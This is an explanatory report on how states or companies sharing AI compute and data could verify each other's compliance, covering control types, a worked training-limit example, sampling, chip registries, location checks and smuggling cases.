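# Verifying shared control of frontier AI compute and data

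## What does it mean to share control of AI compute or data?

Shared control of AI compute means that two or more parties each have a say over the use of AI computing facilities. Compute means the specialised chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation those chips perform. The parties may be states, companies or laboratories. They may pay for one facility together, or each may keep its own and accept limits on it. Similar arrangements can cover datasets.

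Parties have two reasons to want shared control, which are access to computing capacity and mutual restraint. On access, Li and Mueller (2026), in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, argue that shared facilities could give many economies, especially developing ones, computing capacity that they would struggle to build alone. Power, land and advanced chips are scarce, and the United States and China take about 65% of the world's AI investment. On restraint, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, warns that major powers increasingly treat the most capable models as a national security priority, and suggests that trusted ways of checking one another's claims could lower the risk of an arms race. In either case, the parties rely on promises about what happens inside a facility that some of them do not run.

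### Chips, models and data

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Most are GPUs, a type of chip first developed to draw video game graphics. One chip has too little speed and memory for a large model, so engineers connect thousands of them with fast cables to form a cluster. A data center houses the cluster and supplies its electricity and cooling. A job that runs on the chips is called a workload.

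The two main AI workloads are training and inference. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. In training, software runs examples from a dataset through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text, images or other data. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step on numbers with decimal places.

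Compute suits an agreement because the parties can count it and withhold it. Chips are physical objects, and large clusters occupy large buildings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that frontier developers cannot do without them, because the compute used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Supply is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. And while a chip is running one party's job, nobody else can use it.

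Data and weights are different because copying them leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a paperback. An owner who does notice a copy has few remedies. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that once people have downloaded the weights of an openly released model, the developer has little power to control or recall them. The same applies to a dataset that someone has copied off-site.

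A limit on training has to work before or during the run, because anyone with access to the trained model's weights can copy them. A party can stop lending its chips after the run, but it cannot take back those copies. The parties keep some control afterwards because running a model for millions of users also takes many chips, though running it for a small group takes far fewer.

Withholding chips from a developer does not necessarily withhold computation, because the developer can rent time on someone else's chips, possibly in another country. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

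### Five kinds of control

Those customers use chips that they neither own nor touch. There are at least five kinds of control over a data center, and different parties can hold each of them.

- Ownership is legal title to the chips, the building or the data.
- Custody is physical possession. Whoever has it can open a server, move a cable or walk off with a drive.
- Operation is the daily work of scheduling jobs, updating software and deciding who gets an account.
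- Jurisdiction is a government's legal claim to make rules for the site, or for the people and companies that run it.
- The power to authorise or veto is a say over a particular use, such as the start of a large training run. Where specified actions need the consent of more than one party, the parties have joint control.

An investment fund can own chips that sit in a landlord's building while a cloud company operates them for a laboratory. Contracts routinely cover such arrangements. Jurisdiction is more complicated because several governments can claim it at once. A state may claim authority over what happens on its territory and over what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

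*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often the two claims diverge. The researchers collected public records of 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and noted the operators' nationalities. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but these held 48% of the total investment value, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share of the value was 56%. A country can therefore pay for a data center on its own soil while a foreign government has some legal power over the company that runs it. The figures are rough because the data stop in the third quarter of 2024, Chinese projects are badly documented, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which held 36% of the value. They also caution that a government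 with a legal claim may not be able to obtain the data or halt the computing. That depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and what other agreements the countries have.

A veto raises a similar doubt. It may be only a contract clause, in which case the operator's staff can start the forbidden job anyway and the veto holder may learn of it months later. Or the parties may build the veto into the computing system, so that the job will not start unless both consent. Lawyers might describe both arrangements in the same words, but the difference matters to a party that distrusts its partner.

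### The main forms of arrangement

In the least intrusive form of shared control, each party keeps its own facilities, accepts limits on them and lets the other side monitor compliance. This is the natural form for rivals that already have large clusters, because neither has to give up custody. Each party must prove its own compliance as well as check the other's, and the monitoring must also cover facilities that a party has not declared.

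In a jointly funded facility with one host, the partners pool their money and put the chips in one place, on the host's territory or premises. Scientists have long shared expensive machines this way. One large site can be cheaper to build than two, and the partners have only one place to watch. But the host gains custody of the chips and, if it is a state, territorial jurisdiction over them. A partner that falls out with the host cannot easily remove its share of the data center.

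The parties can instead build in a third country. Li and Mueller describe one legal device, the digital embassy, in which a state keeps data, and increasingly workloads, abroad under agreed legal protections. Estonia has such an agreement with Luxembourg. They advise anyone entering a shared arrangement to settle in advance which law prevails in a conflict or an emergency, who may physically enter the facility, and how a party can leave. But a third country has its own interests, and a larger power can pressure it. Moving the chips would also leave the operator's nationality unsettled. US companies may soon find it difficult to use this arrangement. In November 2026, President Trump said he would not allow them to build data centers outside the United States, as WGCU reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

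An independent custodian holds the chips or data on behalf of all the parties and belongs to none of them. It is hard to find one that every party trusts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions a related idea, the neutral data center, which the parties build and guard together so that they do not have to trust an outsider.

The remaining form is pooled data, which parties can combine with any of the other forms. They can exchange copies, after which each relies on the other's word about how it uses them. Or they can keep the data in one facility that runs only approved jobs and releases results but not the underlying records. This second method preserves some power to refuse a use, but someone has to operate the facility and check the results.

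### A running example

Suppose that two parties, A and B, fund a facility with 100,000 AI chips. They might be companies, but the harder case, and the more useful one to keep in mind, is a pair of states that do not trust each other. A hosts the chips and operates the site. The agreement has three terms:

- B may use the facility 40% of the time.
- No training run above 10^26 operations may start unless both A and B consent.
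- Both parties may use a pooled dataset, but only for purposes they have agreed.

B has bought part-ownership, an allotment of time and a veto. A has custody, operation and, if it is a state, territorial jurisdiction, which is nearly everything it would need to ignore B's rights.

How long would a breach take? Assume that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, about the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, on 16-bit numbers. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so assume also that they achieve 40% of that speed. (This 40% utilisation has nothing to do with B's 40% of the time.) The whole site then performs

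100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second,

and reaches the limit in

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

An inspector who came once a quarter could arrive after the run had ended and somebody had copied the weights.

A run on fewer chips takes proportionally longer. If A diverted 5% of the site, or 5,000 chips, to a secret run, the run would take 50 million seconds, about 19 months. So B has far longer to notice a small diversion than a large one, though a small one is presumably easier to hide. Faster chips would shorten both times. With chips three times as fast, a run using the whole site would take under ten days.

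The first two terms also need separate checks. Using only its own 60% of the time, A could pass 10^26 operations in about 48 days, and B could do so with its 40% in about 72. Either party could break the rule on training while staying within its share, and an accurate record of who used the chips and when would not reveal it. To detect a violation by A, B would need to know what workload A ran.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

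Much of the evidence in such an agreement consists of digital records, and three tools from cryptography make records harder to falsify. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. The second tool, a commitment, uses a hash to fix the contents of a record without disclosing them. For example, A hashes its log of the day's workloads tonight and sends B only the hash. If B asks for the log in six months, B can hash the file A hands over and check that the two hashes match, which they won't if A has altered the log. A also adds some random characters to the log before hashing it, since B could otherwise guess at likely logs and test each guess.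 The third tool, a digital signature, identifies who vouches for a record. The signer produces it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. A could still commit to a false log, sign it and present it unaltered six months later, so B also needs some independent way to find out what the chips did.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

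As of early December 2026, there is no binding international agreement to share or limit frontier AI compute. Many developers have voluntarily declared safety-testing protocols, and the United States and China have begun talks.

China and the United States formalized the talks during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists a bilateral dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House announced the same two items. It also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term that does not appear in the Chinese text. Berkowitz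 noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but WGCU reported no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge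 of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

An agreement on compute would require much more from both governments, because chips are among the things they compete over hardest. Zhao expects wider cooperation to remain difficult partly for this reason, and Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Robert Trager, who studies international AI governance at Oxford, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the two governments on the pace of AI development. *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, instead proposes a standard-setting body that would send no inspectors into companies and would rely partly on data from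 the firms that supply developers with compute.

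## What would the parties need to verify?

Before the parties can check a promise, they have to turn it into a statement that evidence could show to be false. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described is not yet such a statement, because no published text defines a major decision or specifies what the human would have to do. The example facility's training limit is closer because it is a specific number, 10^26 operations. But A could train a model for 6 × 10^25 operations, stop, and resume a month later from the saved weights for another 6 × 10^25. Each run would fall under the limit, but the finished model would have taken 1.2 × 10^26. The parties therefore have to agree on whether a resumed run counts as a new one. They also have to agree on when a run starts and how to count lower-precision operations, which many chips perform faster.

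Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even a precise limit on operations may not capture the real aim, such as preventing harmful capabilities. Developers also need less compute over time to reach a given capability, so a fixed limit gradually permits more capable systems.

What the parties can check also affects what they are willing to promise. In 1963 the nuclear powers failed to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests and signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which War on the Rocks notes were the ones that required intrusive verification. Parties to a compute agreement might likewise limit only the training done at their declared sites.

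### The four subgoals

Baker and colleagues call the party whose conduct is in question the prover, and the party that checks it the verifier. The prover starts by declaring its large clusters and what it uses them for. The verifier then has to establish that these declarations are true and complete. Starting from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear inspections, the researchers divide the work into four subgoals:

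- The declared workloads ran as reported.
- Those workloads have the properties that the agreement requires.
- The known sites have no undeclared use.
- No unknown sites exist.

If all four statements hold, the prover cannot have broken the rules on a large scale, because every workload is either declared or undeclared, and every undeclared workload runs at either a known or an unknown site.

Suppose A reports that it used 20,000 of the facility's chips for ten days to adapt a translation model. At the speed assumed earlier, that is about 7 × 10^24 operations, well under the limit. But A might really have spent those ten days on one instalment of training a much larger model. The report would then be false, even though the chips, dates and number of operations were correct. So B has to check what the chips computed, including the weights they started from, as well as how long they ran.

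An accurate report can also describe a breach. A could declare a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations and hope that B overlooks the missing consent. Consent is easy to check if it takes the form of a digital signature on a description of the run. It is harder to check that a job used the pooled dataset for an agreed purpose, because someone has to judge whether the job fits the description.

To rule out undeclared use of the site, B can try to account for all the machine time. The 100,000 chips supply 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If both parties' declared jobs add up to only 2.28 million, the missing 120,000 chip-hours are equivalent to 5,000 chips working around the clock, as in the 19-month secret run described earlier. A might say that those chips were broken or waiting for work, which is plausible at a site this size. B would then need evidence that they were idle.

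How far B must look for unknown sites depends on the wording of the agreement. If the limit covers only training at the shared facility, B mainly has to rule out a hidden cluster inside the building, but A could lawfully do the same training elsewhere. If the limit covers all of A's training, B has to search for hidden clusters across A's territory and perhaps abroad, and A has to do the same for B. This reciprocal problem has received less attention. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 survey of verification and enforcement methods, lists among its limitations that it does not model how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

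Success on one subgoal cannot make up for failure on another. If B has a 95% chance of catching a breach of any of the first three kinds but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, a sensible cheater builds the hidden site, and B's chance of catching the cheater is about 20%. A cheater could also combine small breaches, for example by diverting 3,000 chips at the known site and hiding 2,000 elsewhere. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting each check's threshold at, say, half the amount the agreement is meant to catch.

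The framework covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months. That includes a secret run on 5,000 chips but leaves out many ways of misusing the pooled dataset. For example, A could adapt a small model to a forbidden purpose in an afternoon on a handful of chips. The four subgoals therefore suit the training limit much better than the rule on data.

### What a co-owner needs

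A rival that keeps its own chips mainly needs to know that the other side is not cheating. B part-owns a facility that A operates, so it also needs to know that it is getting what it paid for. B's 40% share averages 960,000 chip-hours a day. Counting chip-hours would not be enough, because A could supply the full number on 40,000 chips scattered around the building with slow connections between them, and B could not train a large model efficiently on those. B would also have to specify the speed of the connections, the proportion of working chips and how often A may interrupt a job. It can measure much of this by timing its ordinary jobs. Special test jobs would be less reliable, because A might recognise them and send them to its best chips.

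B also needs to protect the integrity and secrecy of its jobs. A's staff could tamper with B's training data or return answers from a cheaper model than the one B asked for. B can catch some of this by repeating parts of the work on its own chips. Repeating the work wouldn't reveal whether A had copied B's weights or data, so B also needs protection that prevents A from reading them.

If A cannot see into B's jobs, A cannot easily tell whether B is breaking the training limit within its own share. Each party needs a way to prove facts about its jobs without revealing the jobs' contents to the other.

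B may also care who is using the machine. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides the checks on exported chips into three: where the chips are, who has acquired or gained access to them, and what they are doing. The four subgoals do not list the user's identity separately, but in the example, A could rent part of its 60% to a company or government that B would never have accepted as a partner, without any job breaking the limit on training.

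Some of these checks are much closer to being practical than others. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues rated agreements to pool resources as already verifiable, because joint institutions usually give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pool. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community as one precedent. They rated rules on data center computations as not yet verifiable, but thought they could become so with five years of serious effort. On that view, B could have good evidence about its machine time well before it had good evidence about A's training runs. But the favourable rating for pooling assumes a joint institution, and in the example A runs the site alone.

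### The six layers and the three approaches

Baker and colleagues identify six possible sources of evidence, which they call layers of verification:

- security features built into the AI chips, which could record or certify what the chips ran
- network taps, which copy data passing between chips
- analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programs for the people who build and run AI systems
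- interviews with those people
- national intelligence activities

A complete layer would address all four subgoals, so each additional layer would act as a backup. If two layers each had a 50% chance of catching a breach and failed independently, together they would have a 75% chance. The gain would be smaller if the same trick defeated both. For example, a breach that only a few loyal employees knew about might get past both the whistleblower program and the interviews.

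The researchers say the layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect a determined state could get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Developers of the technical layers often work on only part of the problem. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the accuracy of declared workloads and undeclared use at known sites.

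*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to turn governance goals into checkable claims. It groups the methods into three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by these names, resident inspectors at the example facility would fall under the first, a cryptographic proof that a run stayed below 10^26 operations under the second, and monitoring equipment installed in the building under the third. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

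### What the prover must be able to keep secret

Complete declarations would contain most of what an AI developer wants to protect. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, they include model weights, training code, training data, and users' questions and the model's answers. A verifier that received all this could copy the model. Governments also worry about exposing any military or intelligence projects among the workloads. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would demonstrate compliance may make a state less secure.

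Information about who owns which data centers is less sensitive. It could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The parties might therefore exchange lists of sites openly and keep workload details hidden.

For those details, the aim is to let B learn the result of a check without seeing the material that went into it. In the approach Lawfare describes, one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other receives the result with assurance that the right program ran on the right data. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This leaves open whether the available methods can handle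 the largest workloads.

Limiting the size of the result is a simple and strong protection for large files. If B received 3,000 pass-or-fail answers a day, it would learn at most 3,000 bits. A two-terabyte model contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so extracting it this way would take about 15 million years. The limit protects short secrets less well, because a single answer could reveal whether A was training a model on weapons data. A would therefore want to approve the types of question in advance.

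B may also need to keep its test questions secret. If A knows exactly what B will ask when testing A's models for dangerous capabilities, A can prepare a model to pass. Baker and colleagues suggest running such tests in an environment that hides the questions from A and the model from B, and that releases little more than the verdict.

### How much assurance is enough?

No combination of these methods would give B complete certainty. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level a verifier might accept. For audits of a single company, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of assurance levels to standardise what audits can and cannot conclude. It recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In an agreement between rivals, how much assurance B needs depends partly on what would deter A.

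*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) offers a useful model of such a party. Cryptographers had usually planned for one of two opponents. A semi-honest opponent follows the procedure but tries to learn extra information from the messages it receives. A malicious opponent may do anything, and protocols that defend against it are often inefficient. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They thought this described many businesses, politicians and diplomats.

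Their definition allows that cheating may succeed, but guarantees that the honest party will detect an attempt with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor. In one of their methods, one party prepares several scrambled versions of a computation, and the other chooses all but one to open and inspect. With ten versions, a party that has tampered with one escapes detection only if that version is the one left closed. Together with some other precautions, this gives about a 90% chance of detection.

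In the simplest form of the argument, cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

Suppose that A would gain 10 units of value from a secret training run and lose 30 if caught. Any chance of detection above one in three would then deter A. If A would lose only 8, even certain detection would not deter it.

It also matters whether A keeps the gain after being caught. Aumann and Lindell compare this to letting a bank robber keep the money, and they define a stricter version of their model in which a cheater who is caught gains nothing. With the same numbers, the necessary chance of detection falls from one in three to one in four. If B discovers a training run after A has copied the weights, A can keep the gain, so discovering the run halfway through is much better for B.

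The model assumes that A cares about secrecy. A government that has decided to leave the agreement may not mind if its partner finds out, as long as it gets far enough ahead first.

### Sampling the records

Random checks can produce a high chance of detection at a modest cost. Suppose A records what each chip did in each minute, which makes 144 million records a day, and sends B a commitment to them every night. B then picks some records at random and checks them. If a fraction f of the records are false, and B always recognises a false record when it checks one, each pick has a chance of 1 − f of finding nothing wrong. The chance that n picks turn up at least one false record is

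1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the records are false, B has a 95% chance of finding at least one with 300 random picks. If 0.1% are false, B needs about 3,000 picks for the same chance. In general, B needs about 3/f picks, where f is the fraction of records that are false. The total number of records hardly matters, so B would need about the same number of picks at a site ten times the size.

Diverting 5,000 chips would falsify 5% of the records, and B would have a 95% chance of detecting this with only 59 picks. If deterrence requires only a one-in-three chance of detection, about 400 picks are enough even when 0.1% of the records are false. The 95% is the chance that B would notice if the given fraction of records were false, not how sure B can be of A's honesty after a clean sample.

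When B samples by chip and minute, a job that uses more chip time is more likely to come up. If A instead kept one record per job, a huge secret training run might appear as a single false entry among a million small inference jobs, and B would need about three million random picks, more than the whole list.

Honest records will sometimes fail a check too, because of, say, a software fault or a damaged file. If B checks 3,000 records a day and one honest record in 100,000 fails, it will get about 11 false alarms a year. The parties need to agree on how to investigate each one. Otherwise B may treat a fault as a violation, or A may dismiss a violation as a fault. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to an ambiguous finding, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation, then moving to more intrusive checks or a temporary pause of the cluster.

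The number of failures also helps B detect cheating. If 0.1% of the records were false, B would find about three a day, or 1,100 a year, far more than the usual 11. A less reliable check would make cheating harder to distinguish from honest failures. If 1% of honest records failed, B would have 30 false alarms a day, too many to investigate. The same cheating would add only three more.

B may also need to convince others of its findings. In the basic covert-adversary model, the honest party knows that its partner cheated but cannot prove it to a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model so that the honest party receives a certificate it can publish, and a dishonest party cannot forge one to frame an innocent partner. Similarly, if A digitally signed its records at the facility, it could not later deny having submitted them.

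The sampling formula holds only if A commits to its records before B chooses which ones to check, and A cannot predict the choice. B must also be able to recognise a false record when it checks one. If B recognises only half of the false records it checks, it needs to check about twice as many records.

Sampling is poor at catching brief acts, even when they leave a trace. A secret job that ran for an hour on one server with eight chips would make 480 of that day's 144 million records false, and B would need to check about 900,000 randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of finding it. Someone could copy the pooled dataset onto a drive without using an AI chip, so these records might contain nothing false.

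The formula fails when cheating leaves no record to sample. If A trains a model in a building that B does not know about, every record from the shared facility can be true, and checking more of them will not reveal the training. B needs another way to find out how many chips A has and where they are.

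## How can the parties know where the chips are and that none are hidden?

B can look for hidden chips by tracking each chip from the factory or by searching for buildings that might be data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend doing both but expect tracking chips to be more reliable. A secret data center may be hard to find, and a cheater may not need one large building if it uses distributed training, which spreads a single run over several sites. Chips, however, come from only a few factories, and their supply chain has other bottlenecks besides TSMC. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory used with advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print the processors' finest features.

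### Counting chips from the factory onward

The basic tool is a registry. The factory records a serial number for every finished chip, and each later owner reports where the chip is and when it changes hands. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a central registry of this kind, backed by routine audits and surprise inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded owner of a missing chip responsible, which would give each company in the supply chain a reason to vet its customers. US export law already works somewhat like this. A legal advisory on Mondaq warns data center operators outside the United States that they may be liable for restricted chips in their buildings, even if a tenant owns them.

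A state could leave some chips out of its factories' reports, so B would want to compare those reports with suppliers' sales. Suppose each chip of a certain model needs six stacks of memory. If the chipmaker reports a million chips but the memory companies sold it 6.3 million stacks, it had enough memory for another 50,000 chips. Some of the stacks may have been defective, but then the chipmaker should be able to show them to an inspector.

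At the data center, inspectors check that the numbers add up:

chips now = chips at the last count + arrivals − departures − chips scrapped.

If the shared facility held 100,000 chips last year, received 2,000, sent none away and scrapped 450, the inspectors should find 101,550. A could cheat by reporting working chips as broken and moving them elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data center GPUs at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a facility with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, so 3,000 reported failures would be suspicious. B could also insist on seeing the broken chips before A disposes of them.

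The US government could not yet do this sum for most exported chips. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the government's records show cumulative shipments, which may differ from what is on a site today, and that its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs.

Matching serial numbers is also not enough. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers had shipped the real servers before inspectors came and replaced them with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and to look for tampered labels. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and have it prove its identity cryptographically, a process called attestation.

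B could avoid some visits by asking A to send it particular chips. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the owner is given a chip's serial number and has 24 to 48 hours to deliver that chip to a nearby embassy or consulate. Meeting such a short deadline suggests that the chip was already in the country. B could also watch a site by video, though A might substitute AI-generated footage. To make this harder, an inspector can direct the camera operator in real time and ask for things that A could not have prepared, such as opening a certain server.

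### Locating a chip by signal delay

B can check a chip's location remotely by timing a signal. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result, and the server measures how long this took. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 km away, because the signal had to go there and back. In general,

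distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed.

Light travels through optical fiber at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which would reduce the maximum distance to 100 km. B can rely on this lower limit only if it knows that A did not use a faster link, such as radio.

A can delay a reply but cannot speed it up beyond this limit. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply does not show that it is far away. To confirm a location, B needs a landmark close to it. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested the method on GPUs they rented from cloud providers. Using a network of volunteer-run measuring devices, they showed that one GPU was within 44 km of its claimed data center. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds. They showed that another GPU was within 270 km, in a region with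 fewer nearby devices. In a test of a machine in Bulgaria with sparser landmarks, the tightest distance limit was 3,168 km, which ruled out New York but not Reykjavik.

Reply times also vary because traffic on real networks takes indirect routes and waits in queues. Suppose honest replies take two to eight milliseconds. B has to accept replies of up to eight milliseconds, or it will accuse honest owners. A cheater whose equipment can reply in two then has six milliseconds to spare. According to *5G CATS* (2026), each spare millisecond allows a relay of about 100 km, so the cheater could relay B's question to a chip 600 km away and return the answer in time. *5G CATS* proposes running the check over a low-delay mobile phone service. In simulation, this cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds and allowed the verifier to reject every reply relayed over 300 km.

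The check also depends on the key staying secret. If A extracts the key from a chip, any computer near the landmark can answer for that chip while it works elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. Cost is less of an obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks.

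Even an accurate measurement may not be precise enough for B. A limit of 44 km would show that a chip had not crossed an ocean, but A could have moved it to a hidden building across town. A landmark inside the facility would give a much tighter limit. If a site's location is secret, the chip could measure its own position. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that would do this and then certify only that it was somewhere in a permitted area.

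A chip in a crate or a disconnected cluster cannot reply. B can ask about the serial numbers of chips that don't reply, but a missing reply doesn't prove cheating, because chips fail and networks go down.

### What is in use at the end of 2026

Nvidia has built a commercial system, Fleet Intelligence, that can report where its chips are. Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and the program sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the system, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). At the time, the system covered more than 100,000 GPUs, which is about the size of the example facility and roughly 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that the research group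 Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

The new requirement addresses a weakness that Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* when Nvidia first offered the software. Jacobs judged it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it, and many still can. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement or explained how it will verify locations during government audits. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* found no stated penalties for customers who do not comply. Before the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer with the software.

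A proposed US law, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would make chip tracking a legal duty. As introduced in May 2025, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible signs that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, and the department could keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the version now before Congress would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring. On December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. As of December 5, Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed an annual defense bill every year for half a century.

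An industry group that includes Nvidia objected earlier that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible, but Nvidia's own deployment has weakened that objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a different objection, that a mandatory location feature could give attackers a new way into the chips.

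Even if the act works well, it would provide only part of what A and B need. It covers exported chips, so it would not help China count the chips inside the United States. The records would also belong to one government, and its rival would have no right to inspect them.

### Smuggled chips and chips made before registration

A registry that starts today would not include chips that have already shipped. *How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI's figures to estimate how many of these the parties could find. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The paper estimates that investigators could trace all but around a million of these remaining chips, or 5% of the total. Even when an owner is known, it may not reveal where its chips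 are.

Declarations at the start of an agreement would reduce the gap, since honest owners could register their old chips. Keeping the registry accurate after that would require tracking smuggled chips. Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company typically imports chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

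It can be hard to establish what happened to a large purchase of chips, even afterwards. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators at the nonprofit C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company. The United States and Singapore have been investigating the company for more than a year over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that Nvidia has counted every one of its GPUs there.

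### What could 2% of the chips do?

Suppose that factories have made ten million chips and B cannot account for 2% of them, or 200,000. If each performs 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that speed, as in the earlier examples, together they perform

200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 operations per second.

They would reach the agreement's limit of 10^26 operations in about two weeks (1.25 million seconds). In a year they could perform 2.5 × 10^27 operations, 25 times the limit.

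This is a worst case, because it assumes that A has all the missing chips in one well-connected cluster. In reality, some would be broken and others would belong to unrelated owners. If A had them all but scattered them, slow connections might reduce their utilisation to, say, 10%, and the run would take 58 days. Buying so many on the black market would also be expensive. The Next Web (2026) reported that servers with Nvidia's B300 chips were selling in China for about $1 million each, nearly double the US list price. At eight chips per server, 200,000 chips would cost $25 billion, or more if so large an order raised the price. A large state might consider that affordable.

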